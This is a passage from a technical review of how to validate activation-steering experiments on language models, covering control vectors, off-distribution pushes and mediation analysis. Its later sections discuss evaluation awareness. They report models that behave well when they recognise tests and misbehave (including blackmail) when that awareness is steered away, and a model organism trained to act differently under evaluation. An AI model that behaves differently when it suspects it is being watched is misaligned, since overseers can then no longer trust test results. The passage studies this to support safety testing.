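| + | + | (2, 1) | 1 |
| + | − | (1, 0) | 0.89 |
| − | + | (−1, 0) | −0.89 |
| − | − | (−2, −1) | −1 |

All four stay close to the real vector or its opposite. Two pairs are an extreme case, but large contrast sets can have the same problem.

Directions built from scrambled labels can still cast doubt on an effect that passes other comparisons. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. The models often chose that option, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether their later explanations drew on the expert's opinion. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a direction for the option the expert had named changed the start of the explanation only 0.28% as much as naming another option did. Removing a random direction with realistic variances had a smaller effect, but directions built from scrambled labels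 reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect with edits of similar size. Some of this agreement would be unsurprising if those directions lay close to the real one.

Researchers can also use vectors for other real concepts as controls. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B worked maths examples in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. They then added a vector for the question's language to the examples' activations. For comparison, they tried vectors for the most and least similar languages and random vectors, all scaled to the same length.

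| Vector added | Average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | |
| The question's language | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Most similar language | 63.6% | 2.6 |
| Least similar language | 62.1% | 1.1 |
| Random | 62.4% | 1.4 |

Random vectors had 29% of the full effect, and a similar language's vector had about half. This gradient is better evidence that language matters than a comparison with random vectors alone. However, the researchers chose the layer, strength and token positions based on how well the question's own language vector worked, which may have favoured that vector. The pattern also varied by language. For example, the French vector helped with German questions slightly more than the German vector did.

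A vector for an unrelated concept may have a surprisingly large effect. The news site gentic.news describes a replication on GLM-5 in which a vector about shelf placement changed blackmail rates as much as vectors about evaluations did.

### SteerCheck: 960 comparison vectors

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) combined several of these comparisons. They studied a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, so that it would stop agreeing with users who are wrong. They compared this vector with 320 random vectors, 320 from the top eight directions of the activation subspace and 320 from scrambled labels. They measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers, averaged over 128 questions. Using only neutral prompts, and without looking at these shifts, they set each vector's strength to give an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11.

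The real vector had an average effect of 4.23. For each family of comparison vectors, the p-value was

p = (1 + number of comparison vectors with at least as large an effect) / 321

The researchers adjusted this for testing three families and required a result below 0.01.

| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors that beat the real one | Adjusted p | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one |
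|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The average effect therefore passed two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. Four scrambled vectors beat the real one, and the limit for passing was two. Those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were nearly copies of it.

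Luo and colleagues call this overlap alignment leakage. It may seem odd, because scrambling should cancel whatever the pairs have in common. It does make that common part much smaller, but it shrinks the rest of the vector about as much, and matching the KL then stretches the whole vector back to full strength. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem. The typical overlap is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

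where u is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is high if most of each pair's difference lies along the average difference. It was 0.61 here, close to the 0.58 that the researchers measured as the standard deviation of the cosines. In 21 combinations of contrast set and layer, from two related families of models, the measured value ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

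In every pair in this contrast set, the desired answer began with "No" and the other with "Yes". This shared difference probably added to the overlap. Leakage may also explain why, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a vector built after random relabelling still made the model answer "contradiction". That paper also rescaled its vectors to a fixed length.

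Leakage alone does not make the p-value wrong, because the p-value measures how unusual the result would be if the two sides of each pair were interchangeable. But the test can't show that the vector works better than similar vectors, because many of the comparison vectors are similar to it.

Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 vectors by their cosine with the real one:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Average effect, compared with the real vector's |
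|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since vectors pointing the other way had the opposite effect. But a vector about 73 degrees away from the real one still had nearly three quarters of its effect. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that behaviour cannot identify a unique vector. The groups mix families that also differ in other ways, and they come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

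### What a failed test means

Besides comparing averages, the full SteerCheck test required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst, as measured by its seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions. That effect was −1.50. The vector failed this requirement against all three families, so it failed the test overall.

The researchers ran positive controls on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because failing the test means little if no vector can pass it. A vector for continuing a text in French passed the full test in both models. A vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the passes held when the researchers slightly relaxed the assumption that the two sides of a pair are interchangeable.

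These controls may have made the test easier to pass. To balance the scrambling, the researchers flipped exactly eight pairs in each block of 16, which cancels anything equally present in every pair. The scrambled vectors therefore probably overlap less with the real one than they would if the flips were unbalanced.

Luo and colleagues also built vectors whose alignment with the direction of fastest score increase was known. With an alignment of 0.20, these vectors reliably beat the 95th percentile of all three families, but at 0.15 they did not. The real vector's alignment was 0.154, so a working vector like this one could easily fail the test. They had no such estimate for the test of the worst results. A failure therefore means the researchers have not shown a specific effect, and should not count as evidence that there is none.

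Other tests in the study better show what the vector does. They used two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who gets the fact wrong and one from a user who gets it right. In both models and under two scoring methods, the vector increased support for the truth when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, it also reduced support for the truth when the user was right. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user whether the user was right or wrong.

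The results differed for written answers. Three people rated 1,368 responses and almost always agreed. By their ratings, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without doing worse for users who were right. Qwen's gain was only 1.6 points and not statistically significant, although Qwen was the only model whose multiple-choice effect had carried over to a new set of questions.

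An automatic judge could not replace the raters. The researchers had required it to reach a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 against the human ratings, but it scored 0.56. Macro-F1 averages performance over the categories, and a perfect judge would score 1. The researchers had already used the judge to label 246,528 responses, including those from the comparison vectors, and had to treat all of those labels as exploratory.

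### Why other studies found larger or smaller gaps

Three months after *SteerCheck*, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reported a much clearer separation. The study steered four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and chose strengths that limited the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks. This gave 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Each combination also had 20 comparison vectors of each kind:

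| Comparison | Average gain | Combinations where the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Scrambled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The averages make the contrast with *SteerCheck* look larger than it is. Reversing every sign turns a scrambled vector into its equally likely opposite, so their effects tend to cancel in the average even if each one is large. The last column is closer to what Luo and colleagues tested, and scrambled labels were the hardest comparison there too. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of scrambled vectors in only 53% of combinations. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because each comparison used only 20 vectors.

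The two studies also measured gains differently. In *SteerCheck*, random vectors tended to make the model less sycophantic, with an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down, and counted a change as a gain if it went in the intended direction. A side effect that always lowers sycophancy would count as a gain when steering down and a loss when steering up, so it could cancel out in the average.

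Random vectors did much better in a study of chest X-rays. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, asked three models whether each of 624 images showed pneumonia. They steered with one vector built from statements about pneumonia, one from images, and one from affirmative and negative answers unrelated to the disease. They compared each vector with 20 random ones at the same layer and strength. In the model CheXOne, all three chosen vectors performed within or near the range of the random ones. In MedGemma, so did the image and answer vectors.

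The scoring method explains much of this. The study used F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. MedGemma began with an F1 of 0.576, but answering "yes" to every image would have given 0.769, because 390 of them showed pneumonia. Any vector that made "yes" more likely could therefore look like an improvement. The pneumonia vector raised the score to 0.868, and the answer vector raised it to 0.873.

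Farina and colleagues then used separate images to choose a new cut-off between "yes" and "no" for each condition. MedGemma now scored 0.891 without steering and 0.885 with the pneumonia vector, so the large gain had come from shifting the answers. The disease vectors still helped only in the third model, NV-Reason, where they raised F1 from 0.769 to 0.862 and 0.873. Without steering, this model had assigned almost no probability to either "yes" or "no", so part of the gain may have come from getting it to answer in the expected format.

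The studies also used different strengths. Farina and colleagues tried values up to 500 and kept the one that gave the highest F1, while Raj rejected settings that did too much damage elsewhere. Random vectors are more likely to do as well as the intended one when the push is strong and a general shift in answers can improve the outcome. The model also matters, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found with vectors of equal length.

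The strength of a push can contain information about the task. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusted the strength to the context. Random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, but with this adjustment they were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks. If a method learns when and how hard to push, the strength for the comparison vectors should be learned in the same way.

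### A vector can pass without representing the named concept

If a vector changes the outcome more than comparison vectors that disturb the model equally, its direction matters. The vector may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. MedGemma's pneumonia vector clearly beat the random vectors, yet it did not make the model better at detecting pneumonia.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives another example, from Gemma-3-4B. A vector built to favour correct answers in fact favoured whichever answer was already more probable, right or wrong. On questions the model usually gets right, it would look like a vector for correctness and could easily beat random directions.

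The most useful comparison is therefore often a vector for the strongest rival explanation. In the earlier two-number example, patience depends only on the second entry, cheerfulness. The gratitude vector (2, 1) passes the usual test because it raises patience by 1, while the perpendicular vector (1, −2) lowers it by 2. But a pure cheerfulness vector of the same length, (0, 2.24), raises patience by 2.24.

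## Does steering create a state the model would reach without it?

A steering vector can outperform every comparison vector and still work in a way that never occurs in the unsteered model. Moving a person's arm with an electric current reveals little about how the person normally moves it. Suppose a gratitude vector makes a model more patient, but only at a strength that pushes its activations far beyond anything a thankful text produces. The experiment would show how the model reacts to an unusual disturbance, but not necessarily what gratitude does in ordinary use.

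### An edit that the model uses correctly

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by three Stanford researchers, starts with a task in which the correct internal state is known. The model reads a series of moves and tracks the position they lead to. Each position has a visible part, which depends only on which moves occurred, and a hidden bit (0 or 1), which also depends on their order. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the position after every move, under two sets of rules called Q8 and D8.

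They then edited the activations at the token for the current hidden bit by adding the average difference between the activations for the two values, restricted to 16 directions. They left the written token unchanged, so the text might still read 1 while the activations indicated 0. If later layers use the edited value, the next hidden bit should then follow from 0. The next bit followed from the edited value in 80% of cases under Q8 and 91% under D8, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

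The edit might have supplied a ready-made answer instead of a state, so the researchers ran two controls:

- They kept the edited state and swapped the upcoming move. The model gave the result for the actual move more often than the result for the other move, by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8.
- They copied in an activation from a real run that had the edited state but continued differently. The model followed its own current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8, and the copied run's continuation in the rest.

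The hidden bit was equally readable from the activations at that token in versions of the model that had not learned to write down each position, but editing it there left the next step at chance, so readability alone was not enough. The main results held in a second model, Mistral-7B. These results show that an edit can do what its name implies, although a single bit that a model has learned to write down is a much easier case than gratitude.

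### Pushes far larger than any natural change

The same researchers tested function vectors, the kind that Opiełka and colleagues studied. Under Q8, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the direct edit, so the two interventions would have looked much the same from behaviour alone. But the function vector's push was about twice as large as the direct edit's, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the hidden bit.

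The researchers then tested two ordinary language tasks: Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish, and Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from the present to the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. In a scrambled version, the researchers reassigned the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the function vector to a scrambled prompt largely restored the models' accuracy.

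If the vector works by recreating the model's natural state at that layer, copying in the activation from the correct prompt should also work, and so should the vector scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. The table shows each effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's last-token activations at all the remaining layers.

| Change to the scrambled prompt's run | Qwen | Llama |
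|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural activation, copied in at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Natural difference, stretched to the vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to natural size, it had almost no effect. The researchers chose tasks, layers and strengths at which steering worked well, so these ratios are not typical.

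The comparison can prove only so much, because the natural activation itself had no effect at that layer, and even a perfect imitation of it would fail there. The model may hold the task information at earlier tokens or spread it over several layers. So the vector doesn't work by restoring the natural activation where the researchers added it, but it might still lead to a normal state later in the network. Another test counts somewhat against that. When the researchers subtracted the vector again at a later layer, its task-specific effect disappeared unless that layer was late in the network. The layers in between had apparently not turned the vector into a state that could last without it.

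The study separates three claims that a steering experiment might support:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Hidden-bit edit | Function vector, Llama | Function vector, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | The outcome moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction mattered | Other vectors of the same size do less | Yes | Yes | Only against a random vector |
| The model used the state | The result changes correctly with the next operation | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

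To support the last claim for gratitude, a researcher needs situations where the same state should lead to different choices. A grateful person might wait longer for money but hurry to repay a favour. A steering vector that only makes the model prefer later options would delay both.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also take an unnatural route without an enormous push. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a version of activation patching that copies only the other run's component along a direction v of length 1:

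h′ = h + [(h source − h) · v] · v

Their example is a tiny network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is the third entry plus twice the second, which always equals x. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and wants it to behave as if x were 5.

| Run | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along entry 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
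| Input 1, patched along entries 1 and 2 jointly | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0) divided by √2. The two inputs differ by 4 in entry 1 and not at all in entry 2, so the patch adds 2 to each entry. Entry 1 has no effect on the output. Entry 2, a dormant pathway, is zero in every ordinary run, but after the patch it adds 4 to the output. The output is therefore 5, even though entry 3, which normally carries the input, still holds 1. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that entries 1 and 2 represent the input.

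To detect this, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part that the next step ignores and a remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, the effect depended on variation that the model doesn't use. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Inside one layer's feed-forward block, they trained a direction to reverse the information about which name came first. Patching along the full direction closed 47% of the gap between the two names' scores, but patching along the remainder closed only 13.5%. Patching the block's whole activation widened the gap by 8%. For a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 141% to 128% in the same test.

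Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. They point out that even the direction for entry 3 in the tiny network fails the test, because its remainder has only 20% of the effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Measured the same way, the remainder of the suspicious direction has 40% of the effect. Rescaling both remainders to length 1 gives both the full effect. Either way, the test does not single out the suspicious direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the middle layer can give the suspicious direction the role of entry 3. They consider it more meaningful in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

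Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper argues that several components contribute to this task, so a shift of nearly half the gap matters even if the answer stays the same. That is reasonable, but it means the GPT-2 result shows only a partial effect through a dormant pathway. It doesn't show a wrong mechanism producing the right answer, and how often that happens remained unclear.

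### When does leaving the natural range do harm?

In the tiny network, patching along entry 3 also creates an activation that no input produces. Entries 1 and 3 always match in ordinary runs, but in (1, 0, 5) they differ. The mismatch doesn't affect the output, which ignores entry 1. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such departures harmless, and calls them pernicious if they activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary use. It reports departures from the natural distribution with three common methods: adding a mean difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along learned directions.

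One of their examples applies directly to steering vectors because it uses a mean difference at a strength of 1. A small network adds up the outputs of three units, each outputting zero unless its input is high enough. A total above zero means "class A".

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Example 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Mean | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

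The steering vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to example 1 of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches to "class A" as intended. But the only active unit, which adds entries 1 and 2 and subtracts entries 3 and 4, outputs 0.5 here and zero for both real examples of class A. Steering example 2 of class B also works, but through a unit that is active for a real class A example. Whether the same vector works through a unit that real class A examples activate can therefore depend on the input.

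A hidden pathway may also change the network's behavior in ways the researcher's tests miss. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces "class A" in some contexts but a third class in others.

Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the problem testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted units did nothing on the ordinary test prompts but could respond when an intervention pushed later activations out of their usual range. The researchers could then switch these units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The models' tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

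On the pronoun task, an edited activation's distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at detecting successes through the wrong mechanism. It scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger one.

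A test on later layers did better. It reran each intervention while holding every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When the pathway instead used unusual combinations of neurons that each stayed in range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped on only some tasks.

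In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. For mean-difference vectors, at up to five times their natural strength, the figure was at most 0.2%. These low rates are reassuring for moderate steering on simple grammatical tasks. But the test detected no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed in range, so it would probably have missed similar pathways in unmodified models. The Stanford function vectors were also far stronger than anything tested here.

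### Why a learned direction can outdo the whole state

Training a direction to change the output carries an extra risk, because it can produce a direction that works through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained directions on models in which the planted pathways drove neurons out of range. When these directions succeeded, they worked mainly through the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of cases.

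Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain a related puzzle. Patching along a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, which contains that direction. Let Δ be the natural difference between the activations of two runs, and w the direction in which the output score rises fastest. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

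effect(d) ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

Patching all directions at once has the effect w · Δ, which is the sum of the effects along any full set of perpendicular directions. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than patching everything only because it moves the activation along entry 2, which didn't differ between the two runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching everything has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of a dormant pathway.

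Such excesses were common in six small models, where directions trained in the standard way, to produce the target answer, had significantly larger effects than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Directions trained in the standard way had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that, depending on the model. Directions trained to match that effect typically came within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the objective.

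They recommend reporting the effect of patching a learned direction as a ratio to the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site. In one movie review, patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole activation has no clear effect, an effect from patching a learned direction is not evidence that the model uses that site.

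An ordinary steering vector mostly avoids this problem because it isn't trained on the outcome. The exception is when the researcher chooses its layer and strength by their effect on the outcome. Patching along the plain mean difference produced about 88% of the summed effect of patching everything.

### Checking whether a push stays in the natural range

The simplest check compares the size of the push with the natural differences in the contrast set:

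push ratio = |c·v| / median |h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)|

In the earlier two-pair example, the natural differences have lengths of 3.16 and 1.41, with a median of 2.29. Steering at 0.5 adds a vector of length 1.12, so its ratio to the median is 0.49. The Stanford researchers' function vectors had ratios of 77 and 26, although they compared correct prompts with scrambled ones. A high ratio is a clear warning and makes general disruption more likely. The model of steering in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a language model loses capability as its activations move away from their usual region.

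A low ratio can still hide an unnatural combination. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together:

D² = (h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

Here μ is the average natural activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose an activation has two entries, gratitude and cheerfulness, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, but (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. Both have the same length and each entry is ordinary on its own, but the second distance is larger because gratitude and gloom rarely occur together in this data.

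A researcher can compute D for natural activations that were not used in the estimate, then see where the D values of steered activations fall in that distribution. The estimate requires a very large sample when activations have thousands of dimensions, so Liu and Chen first reduced their activations to 200 dimensions.

The formula also assumes that the activations have a simple shape. *Genesis Steering* (2026) makes this explicit by treating all activations at the same distance as equally typical. If the activations for the seven days of the week formed a ring, its centre would have a distance of 0 even though no day lies there. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the model far from its natural pattern of answers, while steering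 along a curved surface fitted to the activations kept it close to that pattern.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score AI answers, includes a ready-made version of the distance check. It labels a distant activation harmless if it has little effect on the score and pernicious if it has a large effect. These labels are only a reason to investigate further. In Liu and Chen's tests, the Mahalanobis distance at the edited layer scored from 0.28 to 0.82 at detecting successes that came from the wrong mechanism, so researchers should also check the later layers.

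The most direct test is to patch in a natural activation. For gratitude, the researcher could run the model on a story about an unearned favour and on a matched story about a purchase, then copy the activation from the favour story into the other run. The result helps to interpret the vector:

- If both the natural activation and a natural-sized push make the model more patient, the vector may be recreating something the model normally uses.
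- If only the natural activation works, the vector probably misses the part that matters.
- If neither works but a huge push does, the vector acts in some other way, or the relevant state lies elsewhere.

The Stanford researchers also copied the activations at every later layer, which shows whether the natural state can produce the effect at all. A weakness of the patch is that it also copies everything else that differs between the stories. Researchers can also compare the vector with its natural counterpart by behaviour alone, as Fan did with a writing task and Li and colleagues did with a real announcement in the maze.

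### When an unnatural push is acceptable

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure matters depends on the claim. Liu and Chen likewise accept out-of-range activity if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour. A developer who only wants fewer false answers can use a vector that works through an unnatural route, but still needs to test it in many contexts, because a hidden pathway may change the model's behaviour in situations the first tests didn't cover.

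Strong pushes are also useful for exploration, such as testing whether a layer can influence an outcome at all. But a researcher explaining how gratitude normally affects the model's patience should rely on strengths within the natural range and report the effects of stronger pushes separately. If patience rises only outside that range, the researcher has found a way to control the model's choices but has not shown that gratitude ordinarily affects them.

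## Did behaviour change because the concept changed?

Suppose a gratitude vector has passed every check so far. An independent readout confirms that gratitude rose, other vectors that disturb the model equally have less effect, and the push is no larger than natural differences. The vector may still have made the model more patient by some route other than gratitude. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it.

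### Why developers steer models away from suspecting a test

Developers test new models for behaviour such as deception, blackmail and help with crimes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and then behave differently with real users. Developers can check for this by running the same test while using a vector to lower the model's evaluation awareness, and seeing whether it still behaves well.

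Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes experiments of this kind. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was unusually good at recognising them. When the researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They steered it in honeypot scenarios, which give it an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed, and in longer multi-turn audits. They also steered it in tests where it had not mentioned being tested, in case it had recognised them without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos Preview includes the same kind of steering.

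The rise to 8% may mean that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests. But the vector may also have weakened the model's caution directly, in which case it would cause misbehaviour even in a test the model had never recognised. Control vectors are essential here because the shelf-placement vector in the GLM-5 replication also changed blackmail rates.

The inference is easier when researchers have built the link between awareness and behaviour themselves. They do this with a model organism, a model trained to have a property they want to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Tim Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment, meaning ordinary use. Hua's team also taught the model that any contact with a certain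 fictional company was an evaluation. Steering the model toward deployment reduced the type hints even when the prompt still contained an evaluation cue.

The vector came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". These have nothing to do with Python, so it is hard to see how the vector could affect type hints except by changing the model's representation of its situation. Refusal is harder to interpret because safety tests are full of harmful requests. Suspicion of a test and refusal therefore often occur together, and a vector for one may contain some of the other.

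### The effect of the vector and the effect of awareness

*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks*, a recent paper in a psychology methods journal, distinguishes the effect of a manipulation from the effect of the inner state it was meant to produce. Researchers often treat the two as one. Psychologists usually want the effect of the state, but comparing people who received the manipulation with people who did not gives the effect of the manipulation. If the manipulation works on only some people, this comparison may understate the effect of the state, but under other conditions it can overstate it.

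The difference is easiest to see in the terms of mediation analysis, which divides an effect according to the routes it takes. If the relations are roughly linear,

total effect on behaviour = a · b + d

Here a is how much the vector changes the concept, b is how much behaviour changes per unit change in the concept, and d is the vector's effect on behaviour through every other route. The product a · b is the mediated effect, and d is called the direct effect, although it may pass through many layers.

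Researchers can measure the total effect and, with a good readout, a. They want to know b. The paper recommends estimating it with instrumental variables, a method from econometrics that divides one difference by another:

b ≈ (Y with − Y without) / (M with − M without)

Y is the average outcome and M is the average reading of the concept, each taken with and without the intervention. The paper applies this to a large replication study of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Critics had objected to the study's null result because the manipulation had only partly worked. The instrumental-variable estimate, which accounts for this, still supported the null result.

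The ratio equals b + d/a, so it equals b only if d is zero. This condition, called the exclusion restriction, means that the intervention affects the outcome only through the concept.

For example, suppose a vector lowers the probability that a model takes a situation for a test from 0.8 to 0.3, and the model's refusal rate falls from 60% to 50%. The ratio is −10 / −0.5 = 20, so going from no awareness to full awareness appears to raise refusals by 20 percentage points. The following invented cases would all produce these results:

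| True effect of full awareness | Change through awareness | Direct change | Total change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | −10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| None | 0 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| 40 points | −20 | +10 | −10 | 20 |

The estimate is right only in the first case. In the second, awareness has no effect on refusal, and the vector directly makes the model more compliant. A direct effect like this causes a larger error when the vector barely changes the concept. If the vector had lowered awareness by only 0.1, a direct effect of 2 points would have shifted the estimate by 20.

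*Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of the method, calls the exclusion restriction its most critical and typically most controversial assumption. Random assignment does not guarantee it, and fat-handed interventions, which change several causes at once, usually violate it. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains when it holds for beliefs. If news about the economy upsets people, the restriction can still hold as long as the distress affects what they do only by changing their beliefs. It fails if the distress also affects what they do in some other way. Similarly, a vector might make a model generally suspicious. The restriction can still hold if suspicion affects behaviour only by making the model think it is in a test, but a suspicious model may also refuse requests because it distrusts the user, which would violate the restriction.

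### When the ratio comes out impossible

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide enough data to try this on a real model in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They studied QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and counted how often that reasoning mentioned a test. One set of experiments used AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks with tools such as web search. Another used SorryBench, a set of 440 requests that test whether a model refuses.

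They first used Hua and colleagues' method to build a vector from 16 pairs of prompts, then steered the model toward deployment at six layers. Their second intervention, described below, froze selected neurons. The last column is the ratio calculated from their figures, with stated awareness as the concept.

| Intervention | Test | Change in refusals (points) | Change in stated awareness (points) | Ratio |
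|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | AgentHarm | −7.9 | −3.0 | 2.6 |
| Steering vector | SorryBench | −7.7 | −5.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 neurons frozen | AgentHarm | −8.7 | −12.5 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 neurons frozen | SorryBench | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.0 |

A ratio of 2.6 would mean that each run in which the model stopped mentioning a test led to 2.6 fewer refusals. That is impossible, because one run can contain at most one refusal. *Instrumental Variables* points out that researchers can use this limit to test the method's assumptions. The ratio is imprecise, since the fall in stated awareness on AgentHarm was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), while the fall in refusals clearly was (p < 0.0001). Still, the vector probably lowered refusals in some way other than by removing statements about tests. It may have reduced awareness that the model never stated, or acted on refusal directly.

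A ratio below 1 doesn't show that the restriction holds. A stricter test is to examine cases where the intervention could not have changed the concept. The review's example is a study in which some doctors received a letter about flu vaccination. Some patients would have had the vaccine whether or not their doctor got the letter. If the letter affected those patients' health, it must have been through something other than vaccination, such as other precautions the doctor took.

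Feng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on about 400 SorryBench questions in each of three sets of runs, choosing questions on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the selected neurons frozen. Freezing 30,000 selected neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. The model had made no statements about tests that freezing could remove, so the exclusion restriction fails if the concept is *stated* awareness.

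### Freezing the neurons behind statements about tests

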